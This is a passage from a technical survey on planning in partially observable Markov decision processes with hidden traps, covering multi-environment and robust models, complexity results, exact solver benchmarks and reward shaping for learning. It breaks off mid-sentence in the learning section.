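Every variable, including the map, also needs a sensor. A robot may well get its exact position now and then from a satellite or a beacon. But if it can detect a trap only by stepping on it, it has no sensor for the locations of the other traps. The conjecture is therefore much more plausible for a hidden position than for hidden traps.

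Resets don't solve this problem. If a reset keeps the map, it reveals only the agent's position. If it draws a new map, the agent knows the exact state just before the draw, but what it learned about the old map becomes useless. For example, the one-trap version of Grid would become weakly revealing if every step had a small chance of sending the agent back to the start state with a new random layout. But after each reset, the agent's first move out of the corner would hit a trap with probability 1/2. The agent would have to take this risk infinitely often to keep reaching the goal, so its best probability of success would fall from 1 to 0.

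Whether the cheese maze of Chatterjee and colleagues is weakly revealing can depend on where the agent restarts after reaching the goal. In the easiest version, the agent starts in a known cell, its moves never fail, and it restarts in one of three cells with different wall patterns, so it always knows where it is. If it could instead restart in any of the three cells that look identical, an agent that kept pushing against a side wall would never find out which one it was in, and the maze would no longer be weakly revealing.

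### Maps that never change

A different condition fits hidden maps better. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the signal together determine the next state. The environment doesn't have to reveal anything, but once an agent knows its state, it will always know it. More generally, the number of states it considers possible never increases.

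A fixed hidden map with deterministic moves meets this condition. The state consists of the agent's cell and the map's layout. The old cell and the action determine the new cell, and the layout stays the same. Moves may also be random if the agent sees which cell it lands in. The condition fails if the agent can slip without noticing, because an agent that knew its cell before the move would not know which of two cells it was in afterward.

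Strictly speaking, Grid also fails, because its first move leads from the start state to one of two corners that give the same signal. We can easily fix this by removing the start state and letting the agent begin with a belief of 1/2 on each corner. Grid then belongs to an even simpler class, deterministic POMDPs, in which both the moves and the signals are fixed and the agent can have only finitely many beliefs.

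For posterior-deterministic POMDPs, Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates, to any precision, the maximum probability of reaching a target. It also handles reach-avoid objectives, because making every trap inescapable reduces them to reaching the goal. The algorithm runs in triply exponential time.

The algorithm has to deal with evidence that never becomes conclusive. Suppose that in the one-trap version of Grid, a sensor in the starting corner fires with probability 0.9 in one layout and 0.2 in the other. The agent can stay in the corner by pushing against the wall and read the sensor until it is as close to certain of the layout as necessary, but never fully certain. Its probability of reaching the goal without hitting the trap can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1, the value it would have if it knew the layout, although no policy achieves exactly 1. Fijalkow and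 colleagues prove that in general, if the agent can stay among the same supports forever and the possible states produce signals at different rates, it can do as well as if it knew which group of indistinguishable states it was in. If the rates are all the same, waiting gives the agent no information, and the algorithm compares the finitely many beliefs from which the agent could leave. The algorithm also drops states whose probability has become negligible.

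These results cover only reachability. Goal-and-trap objectives are different because small errors can add up over an infinite run. With the same sensor, but with traps that give the same signal as ordinary cells, the agent can read the sensor once per lap and follow the route that its combined readings so far favor. Its chance of choosing the wrong route then shrinks exponentially, so with probability 1 it makes finitely many mistakes and succeeds. If the sensor fires half the time in both layouts, the best achievable probability of success is 1/2. Both versions have the same belief supports, so for silent traps on a fixed map, no method that uses only supports can always be right.

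## Proofs for an unknown map or unknown probabilities

A small made-up example shows why it matters whether the agent notices a trap. The agent stands in a hall with a left door and a right door. One door always leads to the goal and the other always leads to a trap, and the agent returns to the hall after each try. As before, it must reach the goal infinitely often and enter the trap only finitely often.

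If the agent can feel a fall, this is easy. It tries either door, and if it falls, it uses the other one from then on, so it enters the trap at most once.

Now suppose the agent senses only temperature. It gets the signal "warm" with probability 0.8 at the goal and 0.2 at the trap, and "cold" otherwise. Each "warm" signal behind the left door or "cold" signal behind the right door multiplies the odds that the goal is on the left by 4.

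No finite-memory controller succeeds with probability 1 here. Every sequence of signals is possible under both maps, so the controller has the same possible transitions between memory states under both, and therefore the same recurrent classes. In any recurrent class it can reach, it must keep trying at least one door. If the trap is behind that door, the agent falls infinitely often.

A policy with unlimited memory can succeed by following the majority of the evidence and tossing a fair coin when there is a tie. Let the lead be the number of signals so far that point to the true goal door, minus the number that point to the other door. Whichever door the agent tries, the lead rises by 1 with probability 0.8 and falls by 1 with probability 0.2. This is a biased random walk. It has a 0.4 chance of ever returning to its current value, so it visits zero 1/(1 − 0.4) = 5/3 times on average, counting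 the start. The chance that it ever falls to $-k$ is $(1/4)^k$, and if it does, it visits $-k$ another 5/3 times on average, counting the first visit. The agent chooses the trap half the time when the lead is zero and every time when the lead is negative, so the expected number of trap entries is

$$\frac53\left(\frac12+\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{4^k}\right)=\frac53\left(\frac12+\frac13\right)=\frac{25}{18}\approx 1.39.$$

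Because this number is finite, the agent enters the trap finitely often with probability 1, and every other try reaches the goal. No policy does better on average over the two maps. Both doors are equally informative, so the agent can't gain anything by trying the less likely one.

If "warm" has probability $p$ at the goal and $1-p$ at the trap, with $p$ above 1/2, the same calculation gives $1/(2(2p-1)^2)$ expected trap entries. This is 12.5 for $p=0.6$ and 1,250 for $p=0.51$. At $p=0.5$ the signals carry no information, and the best probability of success drops from 1 to 1/2.

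Finite controllers can still succeed with probability close to 1. For example, a controller can count signals until one door is ahead by five, then use that door forever. It needs 11 memory states and succeeds with probability 1024/1025.

### When the agent sees every fall

A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs, called environments, with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The agent always sees the state, but it doesn't know which environment it is in. The environment never changes, and one policy has to work in all of them.

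The doors example fits this model if the agent notices when it falls. The states are the hall, the goal and the trap, and the two environments differ in where each door leads. The agent in Grid can work out its position from its moves, so if we count that position as visible, Grid fits too.

The noisy doors example does not fit the definition of a multi-environment MDP, because a visible state must have the same priority in every environment. The agent sees only which door it took and whether the room was warm, so these observations would have to be the visible states. But the room behind the left door should have priority 2 on one map and priority 3 on the other. Allowing priorities to depend on the environment would change the theory, because finite memory is enough for almost-sure success in multi-environment MDPs, while the noisy doors require unlimited memory.

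*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* proves that, for parity objectives, deciding whether the agent can succeed limit-surely in every environment is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem using polynomial memory, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved this way. The table compares several versions of the problem for parity objectives.

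| Required chance of success | One known MDP | Fixed number of environments | Any list of environments | General POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Arbitrarily close to 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Above 0 | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | undecidable |

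The list of environments can be very long. For example, a 4×4 board has 2¹⁴ possible trap maps. The bound on the algorithm's running time roughly doubles with each environment added to the list.

### Exploring and committing

The algorithm for almost-sure success uses revealing transitions, which are possible in some environments but not in others. Falling behind the left door is one example. When a revealing transition occurs, the agent can permanently cross at least one environment off its list. The algorithm therefore solves the problem for shorter lists first. It then treats each revealing transition as an immediate success or failure, depending on whether the agent can succeed with the environments that remain.

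Next, the algorithm keeps only the states from which the agent could succeed in each environment if it knew which one it was in. It removes any state from which the agent can't be sure of staying within this set, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. From the remaining states, the agent can succeed as follows:

1. It assumes that it is in the first environment on its list and follows a policy that would succeed there, for as many steps as there are states.
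2. If it is now in a recurrent class of that policy in the assumed environment, it keeps following the policy forever. Otherwise, it assumes the next environment and tries again, returning to the first after the last.

The agent eventually commits to some environment, because each time it assumes the true one, it has at least a fixed chance of reaching a recurrent class. Committing to the wrong environment does no harm. If the true environment allows the same transitions within the class, the agent visits the same states infinitely often and succeeds. If not, the agent eventually makes a revealing transition, and the algorithm has already checked that it can succeed from there.

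At the two doors, the agent can assume that the goal is on the left. If it is wrong, it falls once and then knows the map.

Two card games show the difference between almost-sure and limit-sure success. In the first, someone removes a card from a deck of 52, and the agent has one chance to name it. Before guessing, the agent can draw a card, return it and reshuffle as often as it likes. If it waits until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, it knows which card is missing, so it succeeds with probability 1.

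In the second game, someone duplicates one card instead. Any sequence of draws is possible whichever card was duplicated, so the agent can never be certain which one it was. By drawing many times and naming the most frequent card, it can bring its chance of success arbitrarily close to 1, but never to 1.

The number of observations needed depends on how much the environments differ. If a transition's probability differs by $\eta$ between two environments, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about $(2/\eta^2)\ln(2/\varepsilon)$ observations are enough to tell them apart with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$. For an error probability of 1%, a difference of 1/3 requires fewer than 100 observations. A difference of 1/53, as between a duplicated card and a single one, requires about 30,000.

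The agent can also learn from what doesn't happen. Suppose a door to the goal opens with probability 1/10 on each push in one environment and is locked in the other. A one-way hatch leads to the goal if the door is locked and to a permanent trap if it isn't. The agent can push up to 44 times, then take the hatch if the door is still shut. If the door can open, the chance that it stays shut for all 44 pushes is less than 1%. More pushes reduce this risk but never remove it.

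The algorithm for limit-sure success handles both cases by recursion. If the agent can stay in some region in every environment and the transition probabilities there differ, the algorithm divides the list of environments according to those probabilities and solves each part separately. Otherwise, it looks for an environment in which the agent can succeed with probability 1 without reducing its chances in the others. The agent first acts as if it were in that environment and discards it if success takes too long, as with the door and the hatch. With many environments, the hard part is finding a safe order for discarding them.

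Suilen, van der Vegt and Junges (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, had already proved that deciding almost-sure success with Rabin objectives is PSPACE-complete. A Rabin objective can contain several pairs of bad and good sets, and a run needs to satisfy only one pair. In an ordinary MDP, one can solve for each pair separately and combine the results. This fails with several environments, because the same policy may satisfy one pair in one environment and a different pair in another. Their algorithm first considers situations where the agent can't learn anything more, then works back to those where it can.

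The last row of the table also comes from Suilen and colleagues. To have some chance of success in every environment, the agent can pick an environment at random and follow a policy that works there, so checking each environment separately is enough.

### Average success and the worst case

One can give the environments prior probabilities and average over them, instead of requiring a policy to work in every environment. For almost-sure success, both approaches give the same answer. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, show that this is also true for limit-sure success. For example, if every environment has prior probability at least 1/100, a policy that succeeds 99.99% of the time on average must succeed at least 99% of the time in each one.

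For lower probabilities of success, the two approaches differ. Suppose the trap behind one of the two doors is inescapable and the agent gets no hints. If the agent always takes the left door, it cannot succeed on one of the maps, whereas tossing a coin gives it probability 1/2 of success on both. If it knows the prior probability $p$ that the goal is on the left, it doesn't need the coin and can take the more likely door, succeeding with probability $\max(p,1-p)$.

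The worst prior for the agent is $p=1/2$, where its best chance of success is 1/2. This is also the highest probability of success it can guarantee in every environment. Bordais and Raskin prove that, for parity objectives, the highest guaranteed probability always equals the agent's best average probability under the worst prior. The proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, treating the problem as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the environment.

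The worst prior isn't always uniform. In one of their examples, the first deck has three copies of card 1 and two of card 2, while the second has one copy of card 1 and three of card 2. The agent draws once and must guess which card is in the majority. The worst prior gives the first deck probability 15/23, and the agent's best chance of success is then also 15/23, or about 65%. (Bordais and Raskin give 5/6 for the prior and 2/3 for the chance of success, but their deck compositions don't lead to these figures.)

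They also give an algorithm that approximates the best average probability to any precision. It tracks the agent's belief about which environment it is in, which changes only when the agent takes an action whose effects differ between environments. After enough of these actions, under any policy, the agent's belief in at least one environment is almost certainly close to zero. The algorithm then drops that environment, which changes the best probability by at most the agent's remaining belief in it, and continues with the rest.

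This takes exponential memory, or polynomial memory if the probabilities are written in unary, where the number 8 takes eight symbols. Running the algorithm on a fine grid of priors approximates the worst-case value within the same memory bounds, whereas the 2025 algorithm needs doubly exponential memory. Approximating either value is NP-hard even with two environments, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely.

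In a multi-environment MDP, the agent's uncertainty about the environment, measured by entropy, never grows on average. Bordais and Raskin show that every POMDP with this property reduces to a multi-environment MDP with a prior, though the new model may be exponentially larger. The property amounts to the posterior-deterministic condition from the previous section, under which the old state, the action and the signal determine the new state. If the agent can see the priorities, one can therefore approximate the best probability of meeting a parity objective in these POMDPs too. This extends the result of Fijalkow and colleagues for reachability.

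### When the position is hidden too

If the agent can also lose track of its position, each environment on the list is itself a POMDP. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) study finite sets of POMDPs that share their states, actions and signals but may differ in everything else. One of their examples is a plan to protect an endangered bird species when experts disagree about the model and there is no good reason to prefer one expert to another.

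They reduce this problem to a single POMDP by pairing each state with an environment and letting an opponent choose the initial belief. In Grid, each state of this POMDP is again a pair of a cell and a layout. The noisy doors fit this model because it doesn't require the agent to see which room it is in.

Letting an opponent choose the environment also makes no difference to almost-sure success, so the earlier results for POMDPs, with and without finite memory, apply to the paired model.

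The opponent does matter if the agent wants to maximize its expected reward in the worst environment over a fixed number of steps. Brice and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. The agent may need to randomize, but with $n$ environments it can do so just once, by choosing among at most $n$ deterministic policies at the start. This works because a policy's expected rewards in the $n$ environments form a point in $n$-dimensional space, and for any policy, some mixture of at most $n$ deterministic policies does at least as well in every coordinate.

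Their practical algorithm solves problems with horizons of up to seven steps within an hour. That is about one lap of the 4×4 Grid, and no finite horizon can express "infinitely often". (One can also train a single controller on several models at once.)

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, ask which easier kinds of POMDP stay easier with several environments. They also consider rewards over a fixed number of steps. If all moves and signals are deterministic, the problem is NP-complete with one environment or many, which means one can check a suitable solution quickly but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Several deterministic POMDPs with a random choice between them are equivalent to one larger deterministic POMDP with an uncertain initial state, so adding environments doesn't create a new kind of problem.

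The complexity increases more for fully visible MDPs, where the reward problem takes polynomial time with one environment but is PSPACE-complete with several. It is PSPACE-hard even if all the environments have the same transitions and differ only in which label each state shows. The agent then sees a label without knowing which state it stands for, which can be as hard as having its position hidden.

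Giving the agent more memory can make it easier to find the best policy. Suppose there are $n$ environments and the agent receives no useful signals. If the controller has at least $n$ memory states, the problem is NP-complete, because the agent can draw one of $n$ plans at random and remember which one it drew. If the memory is limited to a fixed fraction of $n$, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The agent can no longer coordinate all its random choices, so the solver has to find the right probability for each. With useful signals, the problem can be this hard even with $n$ memory states, because the agent may need its memory for the signals.

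### Probabilities known only within a range

A finite list of environments doesn't cover every kind of uncertainty. For example, an engineer may know only that a robot's wheels slip between 10% and 30% of the time. Such cases require a robust POMDP, in which an opponent picks the transition probabilities from given sets at every step.

This opponent is much more powerful than one that chooses a map only once. In the two-door example, it would choose where each door leads on every try, after the agent has acted, so it would always send the agent into the trap. If the map is fixed and the agent can feel when it falls, the agent falls at most once. Bovy and colleagues therefore consider these methods too conservative for environments that are unknown but don't change.

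We can avoid this by keeping the map in the hidden state and letting the opponent control only the noise. Suppose "warm" has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 at the goal and between 0.1 and 0.4 at the trap. The agent can still follow the majority. The opponent does the most damage by choosing 0.6 at the goal and 0.4 at the trap, which makes the signals least informative, and the expected number of trap entries is then 12.5. If both ranges included 0.5, the opponent could make the signals useless, and the agent could guarantee success with probability only 1/2.

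(Finite-memory controllers that succeed with probability 1 don't need such precise ranges, as long as the model has the right set of possible transitions.)

Latha and colleagues prove that robust POMDPs are equivalent to two-player games with hidden information (partially observable stochastic games). In this equivalence, each set of distributions is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. After the agent acts, the opponent picks a corner, and that corner's distribution determines the next state. By picking corners at random, the opponent can produce any distribution in the set. In the wheel example, the corners are slip rates of 10% and 30%, and choosing between them with a fair coin gives 20%.

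They also construct a robust POMDP from any such game, so results about either one apply to the other. The next table shows what follows when the agent can't see the state. "Sure" means the agent must succeed on every possible run.

| Objective | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Reachability | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if the opponent sees the state, otherwise open | undecidable | undecidable |
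| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if the opponent sees the state, otherwise open | undecidable | undecidable |
| coBüchi | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Parity, including goal-and-trap | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

The problems marked undecidable are already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs, which are robust POMDPs where each set contains a single distribution. If the opponent sees the state, the last three columns are the same as for ordinary POMDPs, so uncertainty about the probabilities doesn't put any of these problems in a harder class.

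Sure success is decidable for every objective because the exact probabilities don't matter. It is a realistic requirement in the one-trap version of Grid, where moves never fail and the first move out of the corner reveals the layout. It is impossible at the noisy doors because the signals could mislead the agent forever, even though the probability of this is 0.

If both sides can see the state, every problem in the table becomes decidable, and almost-sure safety and reachability take linear time. These running times assume the input lists every corner, but even a simple set may have exponentially many. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* gives an algorithm that doesn't need the list. It repeatedly checks whether the agent has an action that might lead to a given set of states whatever distribution the opponent chooses, and whether the opponent can make such a transition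 possible whatever the agent does. Both checks are easy for common kinds of sets of distributions. The algorithm takes polynomial time for any fixed number of priorities, including the three that the goal-and-trap objective needs.

The open entries concern an opponent that, like the agent, sees only part of the state. This makes the opponent weaker but the problem harder to analyze, because a policy may succeed only by exploiting what the opponent doesn't know. In the model of Latha and colleagues, the agent also remembers only its past signals, not the actions it drew at random. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide almost-sure reachability or Büchi objectives in this setting.

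## Tests of exact solvers on grids, mazes and hallways

The theorems bound an algorithm's running time on the worst possible input, which may be a poor guide to its running time on an ordinary maze. Chatterjee and colleagues built what they call the first practical solver for almost-sure temporal logic objectives in POMDPs and presented their tests at a robotics conference in 2015. Their Java program implements the finite-memory algorithm of Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol. They ran it on a 2.0 GHz quad-core computer with 8 GB of memory, roughly equivalent to a good laptop of the time.

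| Problem | States | States after the coBüchi reduction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle, largest version | 15 | 31 | 1.01 s |
| Large cheese maze, hardest version | 23 | 47 | 6.63 s |
| Grid, 4×4 | 33 | 67 | 0.69 s |
| Grid, 8×8 | 129 | 259 | 5.89 s |
| RockSample, largest version | 3,921 | 3,921 | 14.98 s |
| Hallway | 180 | 361 | 5.04 s |
| Hallway 2 | 276 | 553 | 20.02 s |
| Maze A | 263 | 527 | 608.25 s |
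| Maze B | 258 | 517 | 668.17 s |
| Maze C | 116 | 233 | 1.24 s |

In the hallways and in Mazes A to C, the agent must visit two areas infinitely often and two others only finitely often. In RockSample, a rover refuels by sampling good rocks, and it may sample a bad rock or run out of fuel only finitely often.

The number of states explains little about these times. RockSample has seven times as many states as Maze A, but the solver takes 15 seconds on RockSample and ten minutes on Maze A, because the agent can be more uncertain about its state in Maze A. The RockSample rover knows its position and fuel level and is unsure only which of three rocks are good, which leaves at most eight possibilities. The robot in Maze A starts in a random cell and gets no signal outside the four marked areas, so it may have to consider many cells at once.

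The large cheese maze gives the cleanest comparison because its three versions all have 47 states after the reduction and differ only in how many cells the agent can restart in after reaching the goal. As that number increases, the time rises from 0.22 to 0.72 to 6.63 seconds.

When the objective is to visit two areas infinitely often, adding two areas to avoid raises the solving time from 34 to 608 seconds in Maze A and from 25 to 668 seconds in Maze B. This fits the theory, since belief supports are enough for visiting areas infinitely often (a Büchi objective), while avoiding areas also requires a second copy of the maze and flags that mark recurrent states.

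### Two ways to store less

In that algorithm, the controller's record consists of a belief support, flags and priority sets. With 67 states, a single support could be paired with 2³³⁵ combinations of flags and priority sets. No program can list them all, so Chatterjee and colleagues looked for parts of the record they could drop.

One optimization is to keep flags only for states in the current support. The agent can't be in any other state, so the other flags can't affect what it does.

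The other saving is that the solver doesn't need to store priority sets. After the reduction to a coBüchi objective, every state is either good or bad, and a controller that succeeds with probability 1 can only end up in recurrent classes made up entirely of good states. The priority sets are therefore the same for every state.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe these savings as heuristics, but the answer is still exact. A support with $k$ states now needs at most $2^k$ records, so the amount of computation depends much more on the largest support the agent can encounter than on the total number of states. That support can be no larger than the largest set of states that share a signal, and in practice it is often far smaller.

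There is no measured speedup, because the program couldn't solve any of the examples with the heuristics switched off.

### Why the bound is so far from the running time

For a coBüchi objective, the general theorem allows $2^{6|S|}$ memory states. For the reduced 4×4 Grid this is $2^{402}$, or about $10^{121}$, and yet the solver finishes in 0.69 seconds. (The theorem gives a smaller figure, $2^{297}$, when applied to the original 33 states. It counts one and a half copies of the board, while the solver makes two full copies and adds a success state.)

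The bound allows for every subset of the 67 states, every pattern of flags and every collection of priority sets, but almost none of these can occur in Grid. The agent always knows its cell, so it can only be unsure which of two layouts is real, which of the two copies it is in, and whether it has reached the success state. No support has more than five states, and counting all the supports and their flags gives fewer than 2,000 records.

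Larger boards don't change this, because they also have only two layouts. From the 4×4 to the 8×8 board, the number of reduced states grows by a factor of 3.9 and the running time by a factor of 8.5, while the theoretical bound grows by a factor of $2^{1152}$.

The bound has some justification, though. In the POMDP built from loops of prime length, the agent's support never contains more than ten states, one for each loop, but the agent can encounter about 6.5 billion different supports. With $|S|$ states there can be roughly $|S|^k$ supports of size $k$, so even supports of ten states can be too numerous for the solver. The solver is fast when supports are very small, as they are in Grid.

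Hidden traps can easily make supports large. Suppose the 4×4 Grid had 100 possible layouts instead of two. It would have 1,601 states, fewer than half as many as the largest RockSample problem. But after the first move the agent could be in any of 100 corners, and that support alone would have $2^{100}$ patterns of flags, or about $10^{30}$. (A solver written for this case could skip the flags, since moves and signals in Grid are deterministic and supports are enough. The 2015 program handles general POMDPs and doesn't use this fact.)

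Grid has two layouts, both known, so it is a weak test of finding unknown traps. Chatterjee and colleagues say that large supports limit their method, and suggest combining it with abstraction, which merges similar states to make the model smaller.

The experiments were also small, with 43 runs and mazes such as Maze A, which has 84 cells. The results table lists times and sizes but not the answers, so "solved" may sometimes mean that the program proved no finite-memory controller works. When it does find a controller, the results don't show how many traps the agent enters before it stops, or how long it takes between visits to the goal. The solver also had a correct model in every run.

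### Forbidding even one trap entry

Later work on faster solvers often made the objective stricter. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, require the agent to meet the reach-avoid objective almost surely. Belief supports are enough to solve this problem exactly, whatever memory the agent uses. Flags are unnecessary because the agent never has to recover from a trap.

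A support is winning if some policy meets the objective from every state in it. A winning region is a set of winning supports. If a support is winning, so is each of its subsets, because knowing more can't hurt the agent. A solver therefore only has to store the largest winning supports it finds. For example, one stored support of 48 cells covers about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ supports.

The union of two winning supports isn't always winning, because the two may need different actions. In the one-trap version of Grid, the corner of either layout is winning on its own, but the pair of corners isn't. So the solver would return "no" for this maze, although the maze is easy if the agent may enter a trap once.

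To find winning supports, Junges and colleagues use a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula (a SAT solver extended to handle numbers). The formula describes a policy without memory. Its variables represent which actions the policy may take after each signal and whether the agent might reach each state. The constraints require at least one action for every signal and rule out any policy that could reach a trap. Each reachable state also gets a number, with the goal lowest, and in every other reachable state at least one permitted action must have some chance of leading to a state with a lower number. The agent thus always has a chance of reaching the goal, and since it can keep trying, it gets there with probability 1.

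Policies without memory are often too simple. In the small cheese maze, the goal is below the middle of three corridors and the poison is below the other two. The three cells just above the goal and poison look identical, but the agent has to go south from the middle one and north from the outer two, so no memoryless policy works from the outer corridors.

But a memoryless policy works from the two top corners. The agent wanders along the top row until it reaches the middle and then goes south. The solver stores this policy and treats it as a new action, called a shortcut. From an outer corridor, the agent can now go north and take the shortcut. Repeating this step lets the solver combine many simple policies into a complicated one without choosing the amount of memory in advance.

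The method is sound, so every support it reports is winning. It isn't complete, because it may stop before finding a policy that needs more memory than the shortcuts provide.

As an alternative, Junges and colleagues build the whole belief-support MDP in compressed form, using decision diagrams, and give it to a standard model checker. If this method finishes, it finds every winning support. The table shows one problem from each of their six families. Each run used one core of a MacBook Pro, with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The two middle time columns are for the method with shortcuts.

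| Problem | States | Possible supports | Policy for the start | No more policies found | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 226 s | 753 s | out of time |
| Refuel 7,7 | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2 s | 3 s | out of memory |
| Evade 7,2 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 576 s | 613 s | out of time |
| Avoid 7,4 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40 s | 745 s | out of time |
| Intercept 7,2 | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2 s | 86 s | out of time |
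| Obstacle 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | under 1 s | 30 s | out of memory |

The decision diagrams worked for only three of the twelve problems tested. The method with shortcuts solved all twelve, even though it isn't guaranteed to find a policy.

Obstacle is the closest of these problems to a maze with traps. The robot doesn't know exactly where it starts, its moves are unreliable, and it observes only whether it is at a trap or an exit. The traps never move, and the model contains their locations. The 8×8 version has 58 states that look alike, which gives 2⁵⁸ possible supports. Finding a policy still takes less than a second. An earlier SAT method by Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies takes 195 seconds with the best settings Junges and colleagues could find for it.

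The solver searches for policies without listing the supports, so its running time here depends more on how many simple policies it has to combine and how large the formula is than on the number of possible supports. Evade needs only one successful search to find a policy from the start, but its formula has to describe 8,108 states and more than 57,000 transitions, and the search takes most of ten minutes.

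A "yes" for reach-avoid can also solve the original problem. If the agent's support after each restart belongs to the winning region, it can repeat the policy forever, visiting the goal infinitely often without ever entering a trap. (Junges and colleagues also use winning regions to restrict the actions of learning agents.)

A compromise is to count trap entries with an automaton, up to a fixed limit. The remaining requirement is a Büchi objective, so supports are enough again, although each permitted entry adds another copy of the maze. A fixed limit doesn't fully replace allowing any finite number of entries, because in the earlier example with six states that look alike, the agent can succeed with probability 1 but no fixed limit holds with certainty.

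### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

The 2015 timings are now mostly of historical interest, but no newer work directly replaces them. Belly and colleagues released pomdps-reveal, a tool that solves the belief-support MDP and gives exact answers for strongly revealing POMDPs. They tested it on a four-state version of the tiger problem. They describe it as a proof of concept and suggest that the techniques of Junges and colleagues could speed it up.

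In May 2025, Belly and colleagues were improving the experiments for a journal version. The slides *Partially Observable MDPs* (Pérez and Vandenhove, 2026) mention benchmarks from Chmelík, a coauthor of the 2015 tests, and from Cassandra's collection. They give no running times, so they don't show whether the tool is faster than the 2015 program.

Other recent tools solve different problems. In May 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues still described tool support for computing POMDP controllers as limited. In their own tool, a sampling-based planner suggests actions, a learning algorithm turns the suggestions into a finite controller, and a model checker verifies it. If the check fails, the tool uses the failed runs to correct the controller. A controller that passes comes with a proof that the agent avoids bad states forever with more than a given probability, but the proof doesn't cover visiting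 a goal repeatedly.

*REBA* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses parity objectives in environments with continuous positions and sensor readings. Its planner treats a belief as a revelation if it is concentrated enough and the latest reading added enough information. The planner builds a small graph from these revelations, computes a parity policy on it, and uses that policy to guide a search over possible futures. On patrolling and navigation tasks, it did 17% to 47% better than the leading methods tested. But a concentrated belief can still be wrong, so these revelations don't give the certainty that the theorems about revealing POMDPs require.

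The largest grids appear in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*. Its method computes a set of winning supports exactly, then uses sampling to look for actions that put as much of the belief's probability as possible on one of them. If 80% of the belief is on a winning support, the agent can switch to the policy for that support and succeed with probability at least 0.8. The probabilities of two winning supports can't simply be added, because the supports may require different actions.

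One of the tasks is to visit a goal infinitely often and never enter a trap:

| Board | States, including the automaton | Computing winning supports | Planning | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50×50 | 5,000 | 1.8 s | 68 s | 0.530 |
| 100×100 | 20,000 | 30.6 s | 107 s | 0.308 |
| 120×120 | 28,800 | 66.3 s | 184 s | 0.058 |

These boards are much bigger than the 8×8 Grid of 2015, but the agent is nearly as certain of its surroundings. It observes the neighboring cells, and there are half as many signals as cells, so a signal matches only two cells on average. There is also only one map, so the planner knows where the traps are.

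The low probabilities may understate how achievable the task is. On the 50×50 board, the method achieves 0.334 for the easier task of reaching the same goal once without entering a trap. Every run that succeeds at the harder task also succeeds at the easier one, so the best probability for the easier task must be at least the 0.530 achieved for the harder task. The paper attributes the gap to the easier task's larger automaton, which requires more simulations and a deeper search.

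The method can also handle objectives that allow finitely many trap entries. The agent chooses when to declare that it will enter no more traps, and any later entry counts as a failure. In the example with six states that look alike, the agent can alternate its actions ten times before declaring. By then, 98% of its belief is on two states from which it can avoid traps forever, so the method could certify a probability of 0.98, or higher if the agent waits longer.

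The method fails completely on the five-state example where the agent waits longer every round. No matter when the agent makes the declaration, it must still commit infinitely often afterwards, and each commitment might lead to the trap. No support is therefore winning after the declaration, so the method would certify a probability of 0, although the agent can succeed with probability 1.

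## What can be proved about learning from samples

The solvers in the previous section all start from a file describing the environment. A learning agent has no such file and must find a policy from trial runs. The guarantees it can get depend on whether it sees the state and whether a fixed number of steps is enough to tell if the objective is met.

| State | Objective | Guarantee after finitely many samples |
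|---|---|---|
| visible | settled within a fixed number of steps | yes |
| visible | parity, including goal-and-trap | only with extra knowledge of the environment |
| hidden | reward over a fixed number of steps | yes, if the signals carry enough information about the state |
| hidden | parity, including goal-and-trap | none found |

### From automaton to reward

Most learning algorithms maximize a reward, so using one here means turning the objective into a reward. Rewarding each visit to the goal can favor the wrong policy, even without traps. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that makes progress at every step but has a 50% chance of making none at all. The first policy always meets the objective but has an average reward of 0.1 per step, while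 the second averages 0.5 despite meeting the objective only half the time.

Hahn and colleagues' method needs a Büchi automaton, and three states are enough for the goal-and-trap objective. In the first state, neither traps nor goal visits count. At any time, the agent may promise to enter no more traps, like the declaration in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*. This promise moves the automaton to the second state, where each goal visit is an "accepting" step. Entering a trap then moves it to the third state, which it never leaves. After each accepting step, the run ends with a small probability $1-\zeta$. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the run ends this way and no reward otherwise.

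An agent that keeps its promise and visits the goal forever collects the payment with probability 1, however long its laps are. The trouble is that an agent that eventually fails may collect it too, if it visits the goal a few times first. Suppose a policy meets the objective with probability $a$ and makes $f$ accepting steps on average before it settles into its long-run behavior. Its expected reward $r$ then satisfies

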